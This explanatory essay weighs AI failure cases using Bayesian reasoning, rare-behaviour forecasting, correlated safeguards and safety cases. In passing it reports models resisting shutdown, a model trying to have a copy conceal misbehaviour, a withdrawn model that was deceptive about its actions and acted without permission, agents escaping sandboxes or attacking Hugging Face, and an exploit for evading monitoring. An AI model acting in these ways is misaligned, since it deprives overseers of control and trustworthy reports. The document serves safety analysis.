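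The reply to this comment distinguished a model that resists shutdown only to finish a job from one that resists because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself. Either could explain why Ruth's robot stopped her from switching it off while there were still papers on the table, but only the general tendency could explain it if the robot also stopped her after clearing the table. The shutdown experiments interrupted an unfinished task, so a drive to finish it is enough to explain the results. Another participant suggested training a drive into a model and testing whether that drive also leads it to resist.

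In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a broader criticism of research on AI *scheming* (secretly and strategically pursuing the wrong goals). They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They want research on scheming to avoid these mistakes.

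Two of the three complaints apply to some accounts of the shutdown experiments. Calling the behaviour "self-preservation" attributes a motive to a model that may only have been finishing its work. And more trials won't settle whether the model is self-preserving or overzealous without a theory of how the two would behave differently. The third complaint, about anecdotes, doesn't apply to a study with 100,000 trials.

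Defenders of staged cases can argue that a demonstration is meant to show what a system can do, not how often it does it. Crash tests are also staged, and people don't use them to estimate how often accidents happen. A single staged case is also enough to refute a developer's claim that its model always lets people shut it down.

This is a good defence as long as people claim no more than it supports. It doesn't support a headline about how AI systems behave in general, even if the trial is repeated many times. If a model resists shutdown in 5,000 of 10,000 trials, we know its rate of resistance to within about one percentage point, but only for those instructions. We still don't know how often real users give instructions like them. The defence also covers only what the model did. If a model disabled the shutdown mechanism, we would need further tests to show that it wanted to survive.

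### Failures that haven't appeared

No AI in these experiments and incidents forced a person to confirm an easy goal, as Armstrong's delivery robot would. GPT-4o's flattery comes closest, but it was a habit learned from ratings, and OpenAI doesn't report that the model planned to change its own goal. GPT-5.6 Sol accessed information that its testers had hidden, but this is far less extreme than Christiano's story, in which an AI takes over the cameras and keeps showing people false footage.

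No system stopped accepting correction because it had learned enough about what people want. Shutdown resistance looks similar, but an unfinished task explains it without assuming that the model concluded it had learned enough. No AI has filled the world with tiny smiling faces either, though over-optimisation shows that the first step in that argument was right, since a learned score can be accurate on ordinary examples and badly wrong on the ones that an optimiser finds.

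Some of these absences tell us very little. Nobody has built an AI based on extrapolated volition, so the drift towards valuing rocks that Armstrong describes couldn't have occurred. Yudkowsky's smiling-faces AI and Byrnes's agent that blocks complaints are supposed to look well behaved until they become very capable, so both critics would expect good behaviour from weaker systems. We would also see good behaviour if they were wrong, so it doesn't show whether they are right.

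Other failures may be hidden. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR says it could become *more* worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, punishing Christiano's warehouse AI for falsifying figures could teach it either to be honest or to keep the evidence out of the records. According to METR, tests before a model's release can't distinguish between these two outcomes, and an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

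## Deciding how much weight a failure case deserves

Bayes's rule, which Ruth's robot used to learn about her newspapers, can also show how much a failure case should change someone's opinion of a design. Under Christiano's worst-case standard, any plausible failure story is enough to reject a design, but people deciding which designs to fund or release usually need a probability. The inputs in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real design.

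### Finding a failure and failing to repair it

Suppose a design is either *flawed at root*, so that nobody can remove the fault without giving up the main idea, or *merely unfinished*, so that ordinary work would remove it. A judge starts with a 30% chance that it is flawed at root. A critic then finds an obvious failure case. The judge thinks a critic would find one with probability 0.9 if the design is flawed at root and 0.6 if it is merely unfinished, since most early designs have gaps. The new probability of a root flaw is

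$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 39\%$$

The designers make the natural repair, and the failure comes back in a slightly different situation. The judge expected this with probability 0.8 if the design is flawed at root and 0.1 if it is merely unfinished. That gives

$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.8}{0.27 \times 0.8 + 0.42 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.216}{0.258} \approx 84\%$$

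The odds of a root flaw started at 3 to 7. Finding the failure case multiplied them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the failed repair multiplied them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The failed repair shifted the odds more because critics can find obvious failures in designs with or without a root flaw, while a failure that comes back after a sensible repair is common only in designs that have one.

If the repair had worked, the probability would have fallen to 12.5%, well below its starting value. So a critic who publishes a failure case without trying a repair has skipped the more informative test, which might have favoured the designers.

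Other inputs give different results. In each pair below, the first number applies if the design has a root flaw, and the second if it is merely unfinished.

| Situation | Chance of finding a case | Chance that it survives the repair | Root flaw, after the case | Root flaw, after the failed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.1 | 39% | 84% |
| The repair bans only the example | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7 | 39% | 42% |
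| Critics can find such a case against any design | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.1 | 30% | 77% |
| The designers have already spent years removing faults | 0.5, 0.05 | 0.8, 0.4 | 81% | 90% |

A repair that bans only the behavior in the example, such as forbidding the delivery robot to use force, is a poor test because the failure will probably return whatever the design.

In the last row, finding the case matters more than the failed repair. Years of work should have removed the ordinary faults, so an obvious failure that remains is probably one that work couldn't remove. An ordinary fault that lasted this long would probably also be hard to repair, so a failed repair is less surprising.

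The starting probability matters too, so two people could agree about everything the critic found and still disagree about the design. With the original likelihoods, somebody who began at 5% would end at 39%, and somebody who began at 60% would end at 95%.

A judge can also easily count the same evidence several times. Five independent cases, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would raise a probability of 30% to about 77% without anyone trying a repair. But the paint shaker, the forced exercise and the drugged sleep in Byrnes's criticism of the fitness reward all come from one fault, which is that the agent gains by producing the measurements without the fitness. Once a judge has accepted one of these cases, the other two add very little evidence.

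### A rare mistake in a large search

A rare failure can still be almost certain to turn up in a large search. In the earlier example of a model that wrongly rates one plan in a million as excellent, the chance that a search of $N$ independent plans includes at least one such mistake is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

This is about 0.001% for ten plans, 1% for ten thousand, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million.

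However, an AI that finds a mistake won't necessarily choose it. Suppose one plan in a thousand really is excellent. A search of ten million plans then finds about 10,000 excellent plans and 10 mistakes. If the AI picks at random from everything rated excellent, it picks a mistake about 0.1% of the time. If it picks the plan with the highest score, and the mistakes score higher than the excellent plans, it picks a mistake nearly every time.

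Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* gives a reason to expect the mistakes to score higher. He imagines an evil AI confined to designing future worlds and showing them to people. If they approve of a world, it comes about. The AI has to do all this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. People judge each world by limited *inspection criteria*, which include their values, summary measures and all their clever ways of finding out what is really going on. A whole future is far more complicated than these criteria, so the AI can design a *siren world*, which is irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible suffering where they won't find it.

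The argument holds even without the evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search through possible worlds will find them even if nobody designed them. Armstrong doesn't dispute that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, which need extra machinery to conceal the suffering, but he describes a second danger, the *marketing world*. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress the inspector, whether or not it conceals any evil. He compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets that can appear to feel anything. The puppets will score higher on any scale an outside observer can apply, because happy people don't spend their lives proving that they are happy. Adding more checks doesn't solve this, since the search will then favour worlds that pass those checks too.

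He suggests searching less hard. People could choose at random among worlds they find acceptable, or, as one of his readers proposed, take the first acceptable one. In the example with ten million plans, taking the first plan rated excellent would mean looking at about a thousand plans, with a 0.1% chance of choosing a mistake.

He also suggests searching only the worlds that could result from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions. That leaves $2^{25}$ worlds, or about 34 million, which he considers too few to be likely to contain a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimises for passing the inspection. But this depends on how rare marketing worlds are. If they make up one in a million worlds, we should expect about 34 of them in the search, whereas at one in a trillion the chance of finding any is about 0.003%. Nobody knows the true rate, so we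 can't conclude from the size of the search alone that it is safe.

One reader asked how anyone could search through whole universes when no computer could simulate them. The reply was that an early proposal by Christiano involved such a search, and that a similar problem arises if people ask an AI to simulate the results of its own plan and then approve or reject the plan. The second case is much closer to something people might build.

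### Are learned concepts that fragile?

Siren worlds are dangerous only if a search can exploit differences between what people check and what they value. Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit the details of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. If he is right, even a small error in a learned goal could be disastrous.

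The objection is that he may be judging learned concepts by the standards of hand-written ones. Any short rule for recognising a tree would fail badly on some trees, but neural networks learn to recognise trees well from examples. With richer data, including touch, sound and the chance to interact with things, a network might learn concepts very close to ours. Perhaps it could learn what people value much the same way, and small errors would then do little harm.

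Critics reply that a concept can be accurate on ordinary examples and still fail when something optimises against it. If researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image network, they often get noise and strange patterns instead of a recognisable object. Gao and colleagues measured a similar effect in language models, whose answers got worse when the researchers optimised them too heavily for a learned score. Critics also doubt that success with trees will carry over to values. People mostly agree about which things are trees, so they can check what a network has learned, but they disagree about values and even about what values are.

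Defenders have two good answers. An AI could keep improving its concepts as it became more capable, so designers wouldn't have to freeze an early version of those concepts and optimise against it. Designers could also build an AI that tries to help people the way a personal assistant does, without first working out everything its employer values and then maximising it. Critics accept that this changes the problem, but point out that designers still have to specify what helping somebody means.

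The harm from a small scoring error depends partly on what the AI does with the score. A failure case that relies on such an error should therefore count heavily against a design that searches for the highest score, and much less against one that considers only a few ordinary options. Much of the disagreement comes from treating fragility as a property of values alone.

### What a clean test proves

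Designers may answer a failure case by pointing to tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose Ruth's robot completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

If a design's failure rate were above 0.3%, a run of 1,000 trials would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After a run with no failures, the true rate may be far below 0.3%, or even zero. But it could also be just under 0.3%, and at that rate a product that people use a million times a day would fail nearly 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the designers would need about three million trials without a failure.

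A clean run of 1,000 trials is stronger evidence against a flaw that would cause frequent failures than against one that would cause rare failures. If the suspected flaw would cause a failure in one trial out of a hundred, the chance of 1,000 clean trials is only about 0.004%, so the result nearly rules the flaw out. But if failures would appear in only one trial out of 100,000, the run would be clean 99% of the time even with the flaw present, so the judge should hardly change their mind.

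The trials also have to be independent. If the designers test ten situations a hundred times each, and the robot always does the same thing in the same situation, they have effectively run only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Even many independent trials only cover the conditions in which they took place. A thousand evenings is less than three years, so there is about a 76% chance that they don't include a visit from the nephew who comes once in ten years. If Ruth then takes in a lodger who moves newspapers every day, a kind of evening that was rare or absent in the trials becomes normal. The 0.3% bound no longer applies, because it came from a different mixture of evenings.

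The same thing happens when developers update a model, when people use it for something new, when the model detects that it is being tested, or when it becomes better at planning. So if a weak version of Byrnes's agent never blocked complaints in tests, that would give no bound on how often a version that plans better would block them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Testers usually record whether a model's answer to each query was bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will give a bad answer to it. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still have a small chance of answering it.

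Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger set of queries will usually include more extreme ones, so the researchers forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They turn each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to a larger number of queries. In symbols, the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is

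$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{1}{a}(\log n - b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the fitted line, and $a$ is negative.

Some invented numbers show what this can reveal:

| Rarity of the query | Chance that it produces a bad answer | How the figure is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

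The number of zeros halves at each step, which plots as a straight line on the researchers' scale. Someone asking 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly see no bad answers. But a developer who anticipates 100,000 queries should expect one that gets a bad answer about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and tried them on two Anthropic models from 2024 and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability that the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.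 A low forecast leads developers to think a model is safer than it is.

A factor of ten is a wide margin. The forecast is also fitted to only ten points, so it can change with the particular queries in the test. To save computing, most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging complete answers. The method also assumes that later queries will be of the same kind as those in the test, so it could help Ruth's designers forecast the worst of many more ordinary evenings, but not what will happen after the lodger moves in.

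### What to believe and what to do

Two people who agree that a design has an 84% chance of a root flaw can rightly make opposite decisions about it if one is deciding whether to study the design for another year and the other is deciding whether to release it.

Some invented payoffs show why. Suppose designers finish the ordinary work before any release, so only a root flaw can cause harm.

| Decision | Result if there is no root flaw | Result if there is one | Worth doing if the chance of a root flaw is below |
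|---|---|---|---|
| Research the design for another year | 19 | −1 | 95% |
| Release it where people can undo the harm | 10 | −5 | 67% |
| Release it where they can't | 10 | −100 | 9% |

At an 84% chance of failure, the design is still worth researching, because a year's work uses few resources and might lead to something valuable, but it isn't fit for release, even if people could undo the release. At 39%, before anyone has tried a repair, a release that people can undo would be worthwhile. If the repair then works, the chance of failure falls to 12.5%, which is still too high for a release whose harm nobody could undo.

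Whether people can undo the harm therefore matters as much as how likely it is. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, although that didn't undo whatever people had already done with its encouragement. Nobody could withdraw Yudkowsky's hypothetical smiling-faces AI. Designers also have to judge correctly whether a failure would be reversible. If a design's root flaw would lead it to resist correction, its release isn't reversible just because people can switch it off today.

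In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, a decision that shows the difference between studying a system and releasing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe. But OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

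OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. Someone can support such a pause without believing that the training is fundamentally unsafe, because a pause is fairly easy to reverse and gives people time to find out whether a repair works.

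### Safeguards that fail together

A failure case may also matter less if another safeguard would catch the failure. How much less depends on whether the two safeguards fail for the same reasons.

Suppose Ruth's robot has a reviewer, a second program that checks every decision to recycle something. The robot wrongly tries to recycle a paper on 10% of the evenings when Ruth wants one, and the reviewer misses 10% of such mistakes when tested on its own. These are the possible results when they work together:

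| How the two failures are related | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 1% |
| A shared cause makes both fail on 5% of evenings, and the rest of their failures are independent | 5.3% |
| They always fail on the same evenings | 10% |

In the middle row, each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from the shared cause, so the combination is about five times as likely to fail as it would be with independent safeguards. If the designers gave both programs the same false assumption about why Ruth moves newspapers, the reviewer would approve many of the mistakes it was supposed to catch. A recycling box that Ruth empties only once a month would help more, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what she wants.

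Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten safeguards fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is one in ten. How well *defence in depth* (using several safeguards in case some fail) works therefore depends on how much their failures overlap.

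Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI safe. Three appeared earlier in other forms: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the variant in which an AI gives the feedback, and iterated amplification. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then changes them to alter the network's behaviour. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

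They compared these techniques on seven general failure modes:

- *Cost*: safety is so expensive that developers won't pay for it.
- *Capability*: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception*: an AI starts pretending to share people's goals early in its training.
- *Collusion*: AIs that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- *Spread*: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.
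- *Judging*: it isn't much easier to evaluate work than to do it.
- *Generalisation*: good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

"Yes" in the next table means that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
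| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

Iterated amplification has two "unclear" entries because the paper is inconsistent about it. In the summary table, the technique counts as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the discussion, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both.

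The three cheapest ways of supervising an AI's training, at the top of the table, share almost all their failure modes. Developers are likely to combine them because they fit easily into existing language model training, but the combination would add less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because for almost every failure mode on the list, at least one of the two isn't vulnerable. The exception is bad generalisation, which threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

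Dung and Mai acknowledge that this is an exploratory analysis on paper. Two "yes" entries in the same column mean that one condition threatens both techniques, but not that both would fail whenever it arose. The conditions also differ in likelihood and severity, so counting the entries doesn't give a probability of disaster. A "no" means only that the condition doesn't threaten the technique, not that the technique works.

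The table is still useful for judging a failure case. A story about an AI that fools its human raters counts against human feedback. It also weakens the argument for adding a debate judged by people, since both methods rely on people recognising good work. A failure caused by one badly chosen rating scale would matter less, because the debate could still expose it.

OpenAI now says it relies on defence in depth. While a model is in training, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company depends mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can reach. It relies more on the model's own alignment as it gives the model wider access. OpenAI says its agents' July attack on Hugging Face showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. Monitoring can fail too. The Straits Times reports that METR and the research group Redwood found an exploit that agents could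 have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. If an agent can use the same skill at finding software flaws to escape its sandbox and avoid the monitor, the two safeguards aren't independent.

### Recording the failure in a safety case

People judging a complicated system need to track which failure cases its designers have answered. People in some other industries do this with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

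A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A failure case then casts doubt on a particular claim. The designers have to show that the doubt is mistaken, change the design, narrow the claim, or admit that some risk remains.

For Ruth's robot, the main claim might be that it won't permanently destroy anything she wants. The argument could rest on three smaller claims, each with its own doubt:

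| Claim | Doubt | Possible answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knows who moved a newspaper | A nephew sometimes moves them | Add a camera, then run 1,000 trials with visitors | A failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and higher if the visitors behave differently |
| The robot knows why Ruth moved it | She may only be wiping the table | Change the observation model and test it on other objects | Other reasons that nobody has thought of |
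| Ruth can recover anything it recycles | She may empty the box without looking | Show her a list first | She may not read the list |

Writing the argument out like this makes it harder to answer a doubt about one claim with evidence for another. For example, a thousand evenings without a failure or a visitor don't resolve a doubt about what happens when the nephew visits. The written argument also shows what the designers would need to recheck if Ruth's household changed.

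In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something similar for training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it will be difficult to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

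The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes alignment training, containment and monitoring as the three main parts of the guidelines. They call for developers to try repeatedly to break the sandbox using models from the training run itself and to make repairs after each attempt, which is a practical way to check whether a failure survives its repair. They also call for developers to set thresholds for blocking a run and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which is one way a test that finds no failures can mislead. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use, so a run that met them could still produce a model unfit for release.

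As thezvi outlines them, the guidelines also include dissents in the form of *pre-mortems*, in which people suppose that a project has gone badly wrong and work out how it could have happened. They also cover remaining risks, approval by senior leaders, and root-cause investigations of incidents. thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but not enough to count as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model intends or attempts to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That seems right to me, since a failure caught by one safeguard is still evidence about the model and about what the other safeguards may have to deal with.

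By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. A company that writes its own safety case has an obvious interest in finding its answers convincing, so it matters whether outsiders can raise doubts too. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed that month with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six at the company for four months to examine four claims:

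1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Different evidence would count against each claim. One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third, however unusual the circumstances. Clean test results would support the second, but only for the kinds of tests Apollo ran. The fourth supports the third, because a lack of recorded attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected any. A failure case in which a model hides its reasoning therefore weakens both the third and fourth claims, even if nobody has seen a model do it.
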